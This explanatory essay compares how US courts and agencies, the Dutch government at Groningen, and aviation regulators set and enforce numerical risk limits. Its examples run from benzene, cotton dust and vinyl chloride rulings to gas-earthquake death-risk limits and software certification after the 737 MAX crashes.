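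The evidence came from exposures much higher than 10 ppm. The most important study found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers at two Ohio factories, where about 1.4 would have been expected. The study first reported that exposures had generally been below 15 ppm, but old records put them well over 100 ppm at the factory where five of the seven had worked. This hardly mattered under OSHA's policy, which let the agency act without evidence of harm at 10 ppm as long as nobody had proved that level safe.

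The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four, in the Benzene case. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since few people call driving a car unsafe. Before OSHA could set a standard, it had to find that workers faced a significant risk that the standard would reduce. He wrote that a 1 in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant.

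Stevens and two colleagues added that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that the risk was significant. They did not require scientific certainty, and they allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported. Justice William Rehnquist, who cast the fifth vote, thought that Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to decide how safe workplaces should be.

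In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by three colleagues, dissented and accused the plurality of ignoring the Act's plain meaning. The words "no employee" support him. Stevens had to rely on a general definition elsewhere in the Act that requires every standard to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. But Marshall's reading would have given OSHA very wide powers, because employers used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens.

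OSHA might have won if it had calculated the risk. A witness for the industry estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is a yearly risk of up to 1 in 90,000 for each worker, or 1 in 2,000 over a working life of 45 years, which is half the risk in Stevens's example of what a reasonable person might find significant. OSHA rejected the estimate but made no finding to replace it, and said that it had to choose the most protective limit in any case. The Coal Board lost *Edwards* for a similar reason, since it had never compared the risk with the cost, but British law put the burden on the operator, whereas in the Benzene case it fell on the regulator.

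That difference had practical effects. OSHA first tried to set the 1 ppm limit for benzene in 1978 and adopted it in 1987, after assessing the risk. In cottonseed oil mills, all the medical experts agreed that the dust had biological effects similar to those of dust in textile mills, and they recommended monitoring the workers' health. But OSHA decided in 1985 that it had too little evidence of a significant risk to lower the exposure limit, according to a later Justice Department court filing.

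### Cotton dust and the meaning of "feasible"

In the Benzene case, the court did not decide whether OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits once it had found a significant risk. Textile companies raised this question about OSHA's limits on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. An estimated 35,000 current and retired mill workers, or 1 in 12, had its most disabling form, so the risk was plainly significant. OSHA estimated that compliance would cost the industry $656.5 million. The companies argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between that cost and the benefits.

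In the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), known as the Cotton Dust case, five of the eight justices who took part held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", so Congress had already weighed costs against benefits. It had put workers' health above every consideration except those that made protection unachievable. If OSHA weighed costs and benefits again, it might strike a different balance from the one Congress had chosen.

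Together the two cases created a best-effort duty with a threshold. OSHA may not act on an insignificant risk, but it must reduce a significant one as far as the industry can manage. Suppose better ventilation would cost the textile industry $200 million a year and prevent one death a year. Under the British test, if a death is valued at $10 million and the disproportion factor is 10, employers could refuse to spend more than $100 million a year. Under the Cotton Dust ruling, they would have to install the ventilation if the industry as a whole could pay for it and stay in business.

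The duty still contains no hard limit. If the best feasible ventilation left 1 in 100 workers fatally ill, the mills could keep running, because OSHA can set only feasible standards. Congress also refused to let the labour secretary unilaterally close plants that posed an imminent danger, though a British inspector can do roughly that with a prohibition notice.

### Vinyl chloride and the two-step method

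The main instruction in section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 did not mention feasibility. It required the head of the EPA to set emission limits for hazardous pollutants that provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". The EPA had to apply this to vinyl chloride, a strongly carcinogenic gas used to make plastics. It assumed that no concentration was free of risk, so only a limit of zero would be absolutely safe, but it thought such a limit could close the entire industry.

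The EPA therefore adopted a different reading in 1976. It would require the lowest emissions achievable with the best available technology if the cost of closing the industry grossly exceeded the benefit of removing the remaining risk. This is close to the British test, except that the EPA counted closure among the options and HSE does not. Even so, the EPA's reading allowed closure only where the industry was worth little.

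The EPA estimated that uncontrolled plants would cause up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them, and that its rule would cut emissions by 95%. That leaves up to one cancer a year, or an average lifetime risk of about 1 in 66,000 per resident. The EPA never said whether this was safe. After a lawsuit, it proposed stricter limits in 1977, with zero as the eventual goal, but took no final action for more than seven years. It withdrew the proposal in 1985 because no technology had been shown to do consistently better.

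The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the withdrawal in court. It argued that section 112 allowed the EPA to consider only health, so the agency had to prohibit all emissions if it could not identify a harmless level. In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), all eleven judges rejected both this reading and the EPA's. Judge Robert Bork, who had argued the Cotton Dust case for the textile companies and lost, wrote the opinion.

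Bork's strongest argument against the NRDC came from the history of the Act. The Senate had passed a bill that banned every hazardous pollutant unless the evidence showed it was harmless, and Congress had replaced that ban with the words "ample margin of safety". He also doubted that Congress would have closed whole industries without discussing it. According to the EPA, requiring zero emissions of such pollutants would have ended steelmaking, oil refining and electricity generation from coal or nuclear power.

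The EPA's reading failed because it never required anyone to decide what was safe, which is the usual weakness of a best-effort duty. At the hearing, the judges asked the EPA's lawyer about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 ppm. The lawyer said the EPA could set the limit at 99 ppm if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost grossly more than it was worth.

The D.C. Circuit told the EPA to proceed in two steps:

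1. Decide what level of emissions is safe, meaning that the risk is acceptable "in the world in which we live". The EPA may consider only health at this step, and if it finds no acceptable level, the limit is zero.
2. Add an ample margin of safety by setting the limit lower still. The EPA may consider cost and technology here, because they can only make the limit stricter than the first step requires.

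The EPA first sets the risk limit, *L* in the earlier notation, without considering cost, and then applies a best-effort duty below it. British nuclear regulation has a similar structure. The court did not say how to choose the acceptable risk, so an official who knows what industry can achieve might still choose a figure that industry can meet.

The EPA supplied the figures in a 1989 rule on benzene emissions. At the first step, it would normally accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the person most exposed. At the second, it would try to bring as many people as possible below a lifetime risk of 1 in a million. These figures are much stricter than the similar-looking British ones, which are yearly. Over a 70-year life, 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 700,000 a year, which is about 70 times lower than HSE's ceiling for the public.

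After the 1976 rule, the average resident's risk near a vinyl chloride plant would have met the first test. But if someone at the fence breathed ten times the average concentration, their lifetime risk would have been about 1 in 6,600, and the plant would have failed. Under its old reading of the statute, the EPA would not have had to apply this test.

Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990, partly because the EPA had regulated so few pollutants. The EPA now first sets a technology standard that requires plants to match the best performers in their industry. Within eight years it must check whether the remaining risk leaves an ample margin of safety. It still uses the two-step method and the 1989 figures for this second check.

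The Act also lets the president exempt a plant from these rules for up to two years at a time if the technology to comply is not available and national security favours the exemption. This weakens the limit where it matters most, at plants that have no means of complying. In 2025 President Trump used this power for coal-fired power stations, chemical plants and companies that sterilise medical equipment, among others.

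### Adequate protection at nuclear plants

The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". A separate section allows the NRC to impose further measures "to minimize danger to life or property". Neither provision mentions cost. A dispute arose over backfitting, which means ordering changes to a plant that already has a licence. Critics accused the NRC of ignoring old plants that needed improvement and also of ordering expensive changes indiscriminately. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that allowed a backfit only if it made the plant substantially safer and the benefit justified the cost.

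The rule made an exception for changes needed to prevent "undue risk", the NRC's other term for a failure of adequate protection. But the NRC said it would still consider cost when deciding whether to make that standard stricter. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down for this reason in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). It held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, or when it applies the standard to a particular plant, whatever "pleas of poverty" the owner makes. The NRC may use strict cost-benefit analysis for measures that go beyond adequate protection.

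If a plant needs a $500 million cooling system to provide adequate protection, the NRC must order the system even if the owner would go bankrupt. If the plant already provides adequate protection and the same system would avert only $50 million of further harm, the NRC may decline to require it.

The benefits of nuclear power do not count towards adequate protection either. The D.C. Circuit relied on a 1973 decision in which the nuclear regulator reasoned that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". By contrast, European device law takes benefits into account, and British nuclear regulators sometimes consider a plant's usefulness.

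The weak point is the boundary between adequate protection and measures that go beyond it. The court accepted that adequate protection would almost certainly not mean zero risk, and left the NRC to decide how much risk was too much. In 1988 the NRC amended its rule to exclude cost from its decisions when defining, redefining or ensuring adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had brought the first case, sued again and asked for objective criteria to separate the measures that adequate protection requires from optional ones. The D.C. Circuit upheld the amended rule without such criteria in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), but left room to challenge particular decisions.

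Without such criteria, the NRC can still take cost into account by calling an expensive measure optional. An outsider would find this hard to prove because there is no number to compare with the plant's risk. The NRC's 2026 proposal to delete ALARA would make the boundary between required and optional measures more important, since it would remove the operator's general duty to go further.

### Who loses when nobody knows the risk

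Suppose a chemical gives rats cancer at high doses, and experts' estimates of the lifetime risk to people at ordinary exposures range from zero to 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that further study will not settle the question soon.

If the chemical is a food colour, the FDA must ban it because of the result in rats, even though the risk to people is uncertain. If factory workers breathe the chemical, the existing limit stays unless OSHA can show that a significant risk is more likely than not, so the workers bear the risk when the evidence is evenly balanced.

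If a factory releases a substance into the air and estimates of the substance's risk differ, what the factory must do depends on which estimate the EPA adopts. If the EPA puts the risk to the most exposed person at 1 in 1,000, ten times the level it normally accepts, the factory must cut its emissions whatever the cost. If the EPA puts that risk at 1 in 100,000, it can consider cost when deciding whether to require further cuts. The law allows but does not require the EPA to choose a cautious estimate.

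A new reactor with an uncertain accident risk would be treated more like the food colour. The NRC must find that the plant will provide adequate protection before it issues an operating licence, so the plant cannot start if the evidence does not support that finding. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Supreme Court, in a 1961 case about a reactor near Detroit, had accepted that a company could spend money on construction and never receive a licence. The regulator could not count that investment in the company's favour.

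The wording explains much of this variation. Officials can establish as a fact that a substance has been "found to induce cancer", but they have to judge what is "safe", "ample" or "adequate". The consequences of a literal reading probably mattered too. In the Benzene and vinyl chloride cases, the judges refused to believe that Congress would have given an agency such power over American industry without saying so clearly. But *Les v. Reilly* is evidence that courts can enforce clear wording even when doing so is expensive, since the judges there enforced the ban despite the EPA's warnings about its effects.

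Congress has been less willing than the courts to accept those effects. In 1977 it stopped the FDA from banning saccharin, a popular sweetener that had caused tumours in rats, and in 1996 it exempted pesticides from the statutory ban. That ban has lasted longest for products such as dyes, which people can easily do without.

Agencies now have less freedom to reinterpret these laws. From the 1980s, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 but said it was not reopening earlier decisions. An agency that wants to consider cost in the first step of the clean air test, or in deciding what counts as adequate protection, would therefore probably need a new law.

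## The Groningen gas field: a numerical risk limit and the end of production

Europe's largest gas field lies under the northern Dutch province of Groningen. Gas extraction there earned the Netherlands about €363 billion and caused nearly 1,600 earthquakes, according to *Groningers before Gas*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry that ended in 2023. The Dutch government had to decide whether to close the field for safety reasons. In 2015 it adopted a numerical limit on the risk of dying in one of these earthquakes, but the limit was not the main reason production stopped in 2023.

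### Why extracting gas shook the ground

The oil company NAM, which belongs to Shell and ExxonMobil, began production in 1963. The gas fills the pores of a sandstone layer about three kilometres down and helps support the rock above. As NAM removed gas, the pressure fell and the sandstone compacted. Faults cross the field, and stress built up along them until some slipped.

These earthquakes are weak by international standards but do a lot of damage. Natural earthquakes usually start deeper, 10 to 100 kilometres down, so their energy spreads over a much larger area. Groningen's soft clay can also amplify the shaking. The strongest earthquake, near the village of Huizinge on 16 August 2012, had a magnitude of 3.6. It shook the ground about as hard as a 1992 earthquake of magnitude 5.8 near Roermond, in the southern Netherlands.

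### The years without a limit

Experts underestimated the danger for decades. When the geographer Meent van der Sluis blamed gas extraction for an earthquake in 1986, NAM called the idea a fairy tale. An official study accepted the link in 1993 but estimated that no earthquake would exceed magnitude 3.3. The Dutch meteorological institute, KNMI, put the maximum at 3.8 in 1998 and 3.9 in 2004. A NAM director told the inquiry that he had read 3.9 as "a solid upper limit", although KNMI's analysis gave only an 84% probability that the maximum was no higher.

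After Huizinge, two employees of State Supervision of Mines (SodM), the mines inspectorate, checked these figures. KNMI had pooled earthquakes from all the Dutch gas fields. The two looked at Groningen alone and concluded there were too few data to set any maximum. In January 2013 SodM advised the government to cut production as far and as quickly as realistically possible.

Production instead rose that year, to 54 billion cubic metres (bcm). The economics ministry argued that the country needed the gas. Groningen gas has a lower energy content than most natural gas, and Dutch boilers and cookers ran only on gas of that quality. But companies can dilute richer gas with nitrogen to match it. In November 2012 GasTerra, which sold the gas, told officials that dilution could supply 20 bcm a year. The parliamentary committee of inquiry found that the officials did not pass this on to the minister.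 For 2014 the minister proposed a cap of 40 bcm, but the finance minister was worried about the budget and the cabinet settled on 42.5 bcm.

Several former heads of SodM told the inquiry that production at a smaller field would have had to stop immediately after such strong earthquakes. SodM also had no figure for how much risk was too much. It could advise that producing less was safer, but that gave no clear level above zero at which to stop cutting production. Shell also saw this prospect and called it an "anchorless quagmire".

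### The limit and its legal status

In 2015 the government asked a committee chaired by Henry Meijdam (the Commissie-Meijdam) what the limit should be. The committee recommended a maximum yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 that a person in or near a building dies because a gas earthquake brings down all or part of it. Its final advice, *Handelingsperspectief voor Groningen* (2015), explains that people in Groningen should be as safe as people elsewhere in the country. The Netherlands already used the same figure for existing buildings and for dikes. The limit is ten times stricter than the British ceiling for the public.

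For existing houses, a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 was temporarily acceptable if the house was strengthened within a reasonable time, which is usually five years in the building industry. Houses with a risk above 1 in 10,000 had priority, and the committee thought their occupants should be able to sell and leave.

The economics minister, Henk Kamp, accepted these figures in his letter to parliament, *Gaswinning Groningen-veld* (2015). He left the length of the grace period open until he could set a realistic one. The letter made the standard for existing houses ten times stricter. An earlier panel had chosen 1 in 10,000 partly because of how many houses would need strengthening, so feasibility had influenced the Dutch limit as it had the British ones.

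The limit was ministerial policy. Under the Mining Act, NAM needed the minister's consent to its production plan, and the minister weighed residents' safety against the need for gas. In the 2018 decision, the limit appeared only in the minister's reasons. Residents objected, but the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest administrative court, found this sufficient in *Uitspraak 201810054/1/A1* (2019). If a house failed the test, the remedy was to strengthen the house, and NAM could keep producing. The committee had also proposed requiring NAM to produce less wherever the shaking exceeded the levels on a KNMI map, but Kamp put off a decision on that.

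### From gas production to a risk of death

NAM calculated the risk in four steps:

1. Production: the model estimates how far the planned production will compact the sandstone, and how often earthquakes of each strength will follow. For 2018, NAM put the chance of one at least as strong as Huizinge at 13.4%.
2. Ground motion: it estimates how hard each earthquake would shake the ground at each place, given the distance and the soil.
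3. Collapse: NAM sorted buildings into about 60 types and estimated how likely each type is to collapse at a given level of shaking.
4. Death: it estimates how likely a collapse is to kill someone in or near the building, assuming that the person never leaves.

For each level of shaking, the model multiplies the yearly chance of that shaking by the chance of collapse and the chance of death, and then adds up the results. Suppose only one level matters. It occurs once in 500 years, it has a 5% chance of bringing the house down, and a collapse has a 20% chance of killing the occupant. The yearly risk is

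0.002 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

This risk is twice the limit. Strengthening the house until its chance of collapse is 2% would reduce the risk to 1 in 125,000, as would cutting production until such shaking came only once in 1,250 years.

Errors in the steps also multiply. If all three numbers are really double their estimates, the risk is eight times the estimate, or 1 in 6,250, which is above even the temporary limit.

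In June 2018 NAM forecast how many buildings would exceed the risk limit if nobody strengthened them, assuming that production fell in line with government plans. It expected no building to exceed a risk of 1 in 10,000.

| Year | Buildings above 1 in 100,000, average weather | Buildings above 1 in 100,000, cold weather |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,478 | 2,521 |
| 2020 | 1,354 | 2,164 |
| 2021 | 1,109 | 1,726 |
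| 2022 | 678 | 1,197 |
| 2023 | 225 | 466 |

The minister concluded that production complied with the risk policy, provided that these buildings were strengthened in time. He let production vary with the temperature, from about 15 bcm in a very warm year to 25.5 bcm in a very cold one. In a cold year, NAM would therefore produce more gas, which would put about 1,000 more buildings over the limit.

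### What happened when the estimates changed

A change in the model can make an unaltered house fail a limit like this that it met the year before. An early estimate after the Huizinge earthquake put 90% of the houses within 15 kilometres of the epicentre at a risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, so they would have failed the later limit. By 2018 NAM estimated that 1,478 buildings in the whole region failed it. Production had more than halved by then, but NAM had also rebuilt its models.

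SodM and the Mining Council, an advisory body, recommended adding a margin for uncertainty to the new figure. This added 7,034 buildings to the list that met the limit on NAM's calculation but might fail it if the true risk was towards the high end of the range. With similar or adjoining buildings, and others already under review, the list reached 11,671. The margin affected which houses engineers inspected but did not reduce the amount of gas NAM could produce.

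Residents told the court that the model classed some houses as safe that were unsafe in practice, and others as unsafe that were sound. The minister replied that the model's estimates were cautious, partly because actual production was lower than the model assumed and nobody is at home all the time. The Raad van State agreed with him. It held that a model becomes invalid only when its results depart too far from what one can reasonably expect in reality. This was hard for residents to show because NAM had built the model and the research institute TNO knew of no other that covered the whole chain and used Groningen data. Independent experts had, however, reviewed NAM's model. TNO later took over responsibility for assessing the risk from NAM, according to KEM (2025), a government research programme on the effects of mining.

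### The court rulings

The Council of State could not set a safe level of production itself, but it could annul a decision that the minister had not justified properly. In November 2015 it annulled a plan for 33 bcm a year and temporarily allowed 27 bcm.

The minister then approved production of 21.6 bcm a year for five years. He had already adopted a limit on the risk to residents, but he argued that this risk was impossible to assess. According to the Raad van State's *New decision needed on gas extraction in Groningen* (2017), the court called it "unacceptable" to fix production for five years without assessing the risk. It annulled the decision. Annulment alone would have revived a 2007 plan with no cap, so the court let NAM keep producing 21.6 bcm a year for the time being, although nobody had shown that this level met the risk limit.

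The court had NAM's new figures when it ruled in 2019. Some residents wanted a limit of 1 in a million, which the Netherlands uses for industrial plants. The court held that the minister could instead use the limit used for storms and floods. It also let him leave out the combined risk from earthquakes and other dangers, such as chemical leaks, because Dutch policy does not add up such risks in other areas either.

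The judges were stricter about harms that the limit does not measure. They held that safety also covers stress, ill health and the fear of living in an unsafe house. The minister could address these harms by ending production as soon as possible, but he had to explain why he could not end it sooner.

### The decision to stop

In January 2018 a magnitude 3.4 earthquake near Zeerijp damaged more than 900 homes. SodM advised cutting production to 12 bcm, and its assessment covered fear and falling property values as well as physical danger, according to NL Times' *Dutch told to slash gas extraction by half to stop earthquakes* (2018). SodM had already arrived at about 12 bcm in December 2012, according to a chronology by SP Groningen, the provincial branch of the Socialist Party.

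In March 2018 Eric Wiebes, the new economics minister, announced that production would end by 2030. Another earthquake of magnitude 3.4, in May 2019, led the government to bring the date forward to 2022, after which the field would serve only as a reserve for very cold winters. NAM ended regular production on 1 October 2023. A law that took effect in April 2024 closed the field for good.

### How much the limit contributed

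Nearly half of the fall in production came before the limit could have had much effect. According to SP Groningen, production fell from 53.9 bcm in 2013 to 28.1 bcm in 2015, and Kamp adopted the limit only in November 2015. The limit probably helped after that, because it gave residents and judges a specific question to put to the minister. It also determined which houses had priority for strengthening.

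The risk limit does not explain why Wiebes chose zero instead of SodM's 12 bcm. The cabinet cited residents' fear and the scale of the damage, and it did not think the country could keep extracting gas while running a huge programme of compensation and repair. Damage claims had risen from about 2,000 in 2012 to about 20,000 in 2015 and 2016, according to *Groningen gas*, an analysis by the Dutch research institute HCSS. A reversal of the burden of proof had also made those claims more expensive for the industry.

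Thousands of residents joined torchlit marches between 2016 and 2018, but the parliamentary committee of inquiry found that a criminal case had more effect. In 2017 a court ordered prosecutors to investigate whether NAM was criminally liable. Shell and ExxonMobil no longer wanted NAM to be responsible for the consequences of gas extraction, and even before the Zeerijp earthquake both had plans to end production.

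Closing the field had also become cheaper. The state's gas revenue fell from €15.3 billion in 2013 to €3.2 billion in 2017, and the economy had improved. But low revenue cannot fully explain the closure, because the government kept to its plan when gas prices soared in 2022.

A hard limit without a grace period would have forced NAM to stop production or cut it much further in 2015. The limit did have a grace period, and its deadline kept moving. By early 2023, about 30% of the 27,000 buildings in the strengthening programme were finished, and the rest would take until at least 2028, thirteen years after Kamp's letter. Many of these buildings may have met the limit all along, but their occupants had to wait years to find out.

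The committee of inquiry also thought the limit was too narrow. After an earthquake at Wirdum in October 2022, residents made 19 reports of acutely unsafe situations, while the oil companies maintained that extraction was "technically safe".

### Calls to reopen the field

The Netherlands entered the winter of 2026 with historically low gas stocks. According to GIC's *Groningse gasputten toch openhouden als noodvoorraad?* (2026), a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz had raised prices, and the government had cut its target for filling gas storage to 64%, which the minister considered ample. George Verberg, a former director of the gas company Gasunie, wants to keep some Groningen wells usable in case Russia or the United States restricts supplies (GIC's *Wat als Trump en Poetin de gaskraan dichtdraaien?*, 2026). Van Houwelingen asked in parliament how much time and money an emergency restart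 would take (*De gasvelden in Groningen*, 2026).

JA21, a right-wing party, has proposed a law to keep the field as an emergency reserve. Authorities in Groningen and northern Drenthe rejected the idea in October 2026 because the government had promised permanent closure, according to Groninger Krant's *Groningen en Noord-Drenthe willen geen gasnoodreserve in Groningenveld* (2026).

NAM is dismantling its installations. It reports that earthquakes are becoming less frequent but that a stronger one is still possible (OOG Groningen, *NAM maakte vorig jaar 400 miljoen winst*, 2026). Workers are also filling the wells with cement. In *The Dutch are filling gas wells with cement*, Garicano (2026) argues that this does not improve safety, because the wells are already inactive, and that its purpose is to stop a later government from restarting production. The cement would improve safety only if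 a later government would otherwise restart production and cause more earthquakes.

The numerical limit might not prevent production from restarting. In 2018, NAM forecast that fewer than 100 buildings would fail to meet the limit from 2024 in average weather, at a time when the government still planned some production. The larger obstacles are the closure law, which parliament could repeal, and the sealing of wells with cement, which becomes harder to reverse as more wells are sealed.

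## Aircraft software: a one-in-a-billion limit that testing cannot confirm

The engineers who modelled the risk at Groningen had hundreds of earthquakes to learn from, but makers of large aircraft have to show that certain failures are so unlikely that none is ever expected to happen. They can usually do this by calculation for mechanical and electrical parts but not for software, so regulators check how carefully the maker developed the software instead of estimating how often it will fail.

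### The rule and where the number came from

Section 25.1309 of the American aviation regulations sets stricter limits for failures with worse consequences. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Every catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single fault. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the rule, defines "extremely improbable" to mean that nobody expects the failure to happen during the working life of all aircraft of that type. This corresponds to a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. European regulators use the same terms.

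The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the chance of a severe accident at about 1 in a million per flight hour and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of such accidents. They decided that all of Concorde's systems together should cause fewer than one in 10 million hours. Checking that total was laborious, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share:

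1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the figure. The assumption of 100 possible failures matters because an aircraft with 1,000, each just inside the limit, could crash once in a million hours from system failures alone, which equals the total accident rate the British started with.

The rule is legally binding, but the one-in-a-billion figure is only guidance. The FAA may accept an estimate up to three times that figure because failure data are imprecise. It may also reject an estimate that meets the figure if experience suggests that the failure can occur.

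The ban on single faults applies separately. A maker may not let the aircraft depend on one valve, even if calculations show that the valve will fail only once in 100 billion hours. The FAA makes an exception only where any experienced person would conclude that the fault would not happen, and it does not allow probability calculations in that judgement. Inspectors can check compliance with this ban by studying the design.

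The rule also contains a best-effort duty. Some faults stay hidden until a second one exposes them, as when a backup pump breaks without setting off a warning. Makers must eliminate such faults as far as practical and limit how long the rest can go unnoticed. One accepted method keeps the failure rate times the time between checks below 1 in 1,000. A pump that breaks once in 100,000 hours would need a check every 100 hours.

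### Why nobody can test for it

Hardware makers reach one in a billion by using backups. If two separate channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. This works because separate parts usually wear out at different times. Software instead fails when it receives inputs that its designers handled wrongly, and two computers running the same program will then fail together.

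The obvious alternative is to run the software for a long time and count the failures. If it fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of *T* hours without a failure is e^(−*λT*). After a clean test, the 95% upper bound on *λ* is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* ≈ 3/*T*

A clean test of 1,000 hours therefore shows only that the software fails less than about once in 333 hours. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, the maker would need 3 billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years on one test rig. A thousand rigs would still need 340 years. If the software failed during the test, the programmers could not correct it and keep counting from the earlier hours, because the correction might introduce a new fault.

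In 1993 two papers argued that cleverer methods could not close this gap. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli first considered extrapolation, in which engineers record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and project the trend forward. They applied this to six programs from an earlier experiment, with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

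Butler and Finelli then considered having several teams write the same program separately, so that the computers can outvote a faulty version. This would make failures very rare if the versions failed independently. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions, several versions often failed on the same input, far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone to handle correctly. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding requirement or give up trying to confirm the existing one by experiment.

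Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees *T* hours without a failure should give even odds on another *T* hours without one. A short test could be sufficient only if the observer already had strong confidence in the software. A maker could base that confidence on the record of its development method, but even if the method had succeeded on all ten previous projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance of success on the next, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the software misses its target. The maker would also struggle to confirm that the first ten had succeeded.

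They estimated that if one particular failure just met the limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 1 in 10 chance of suffering it, so they did not think the limit itself was absurd. They objected that nobody could know whether software met the limit until the fleet had flown for a very long time.

### What regulators require instead

The FAA had already accepted much of this. Its *System Design and Analysis* (1988), an earlier edition of its guidance, states that "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that may remain after testing. The document refers manufacturers to DO-178, an industry standard whose current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011.

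Under DO-178C, software receives a development assurance level, from A to E, rather than a probability of failure. The level depends on the worst failure the software could contribute to, and it determines how many objectives the maker must meet.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour for the failure | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
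| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 |

The objectives mostly concern planning, written requirements, reviews and tests. The maker must trace the code back to requirements and show that its tests exercise the code thoroughly. Suppose a program applies the brakes if the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them. At level C, one test in which both conditions hold is enough, because it runs the braking instruction. Level B adds a test in which the brakes stay off. Level A requires a third test, so that together the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

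This turns a limit on outcomes into a duty about effort. The duty is narrower than the British one, because a maker that has met every objective does not have to consider what else would be reasonable. The permitted failure rate is a hundred times lower at level A than at level B. To reach level A, the maker must meet two more objectives, pass stricter tests and have more of its work checked independently, but nobody has shown that this extra work makes software fail a hundred times less often.

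Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that others had used their argument to defend this arrangement, on the grounds that regulators cannot demand an impossible proof. In their view, good development practice is evidence that the software may contain no faults. If there is a 99% chance of that, the software may well run for decades without failing, even though nobody has measured its failure rate. They wanted the industry to collect data on how often its methods produce fault-free software.

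*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) builds on the idea. Regulators certifying a new aircraft need confidence only in the first six months of flights by a small fleet. If those flights go well, they provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. This reasonably describes how trust in an aircraft grows, but it makes the early passengers part of the test. The evidence also builds up slowly. The paper counts over 62 million flights by the Airbus A320 series. Even if software had caused no crash on any of them, the 3/*T* formula would give an upper bound of about one software-caused crash in 21 million flights.

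In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop questions whether such high reliability is necessary. A software failure need not cause an accident if the crew or another system can recover from it. The maker can also correct a fault once it has appeared. This argument applies only where recovery is likely.

British nuclear guidance was more cautious. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, it told designers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection must add a separate system. If a simple backup fails once in 1,000 demands, and its failures are independent of the software's, both will fail together once in 10 million demands. The risk limit can then stay binding, because nobody claims more for the software than the evidence can support. This approach is easier for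 a reactor, which can shut down, than for an aircraft in flight.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The safety requirements depend on how a failure is classified, so one optimistic classification can weaken all of them. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The limit for a major failure was 10,000 times looser than for a catastrophic one, and the ban on single faults did not apply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

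The assumption about pilots mattered so much because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. Even under the FAA's 2024 guidance, a maker may assume the crew will respond successfully if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. A congressional investigation found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

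*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes aviation as a model for regulating AI, reports that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That record is impressive, but it excludes cases like MCAS, where the software met its written requirements but the requirements themselves were dangerous.

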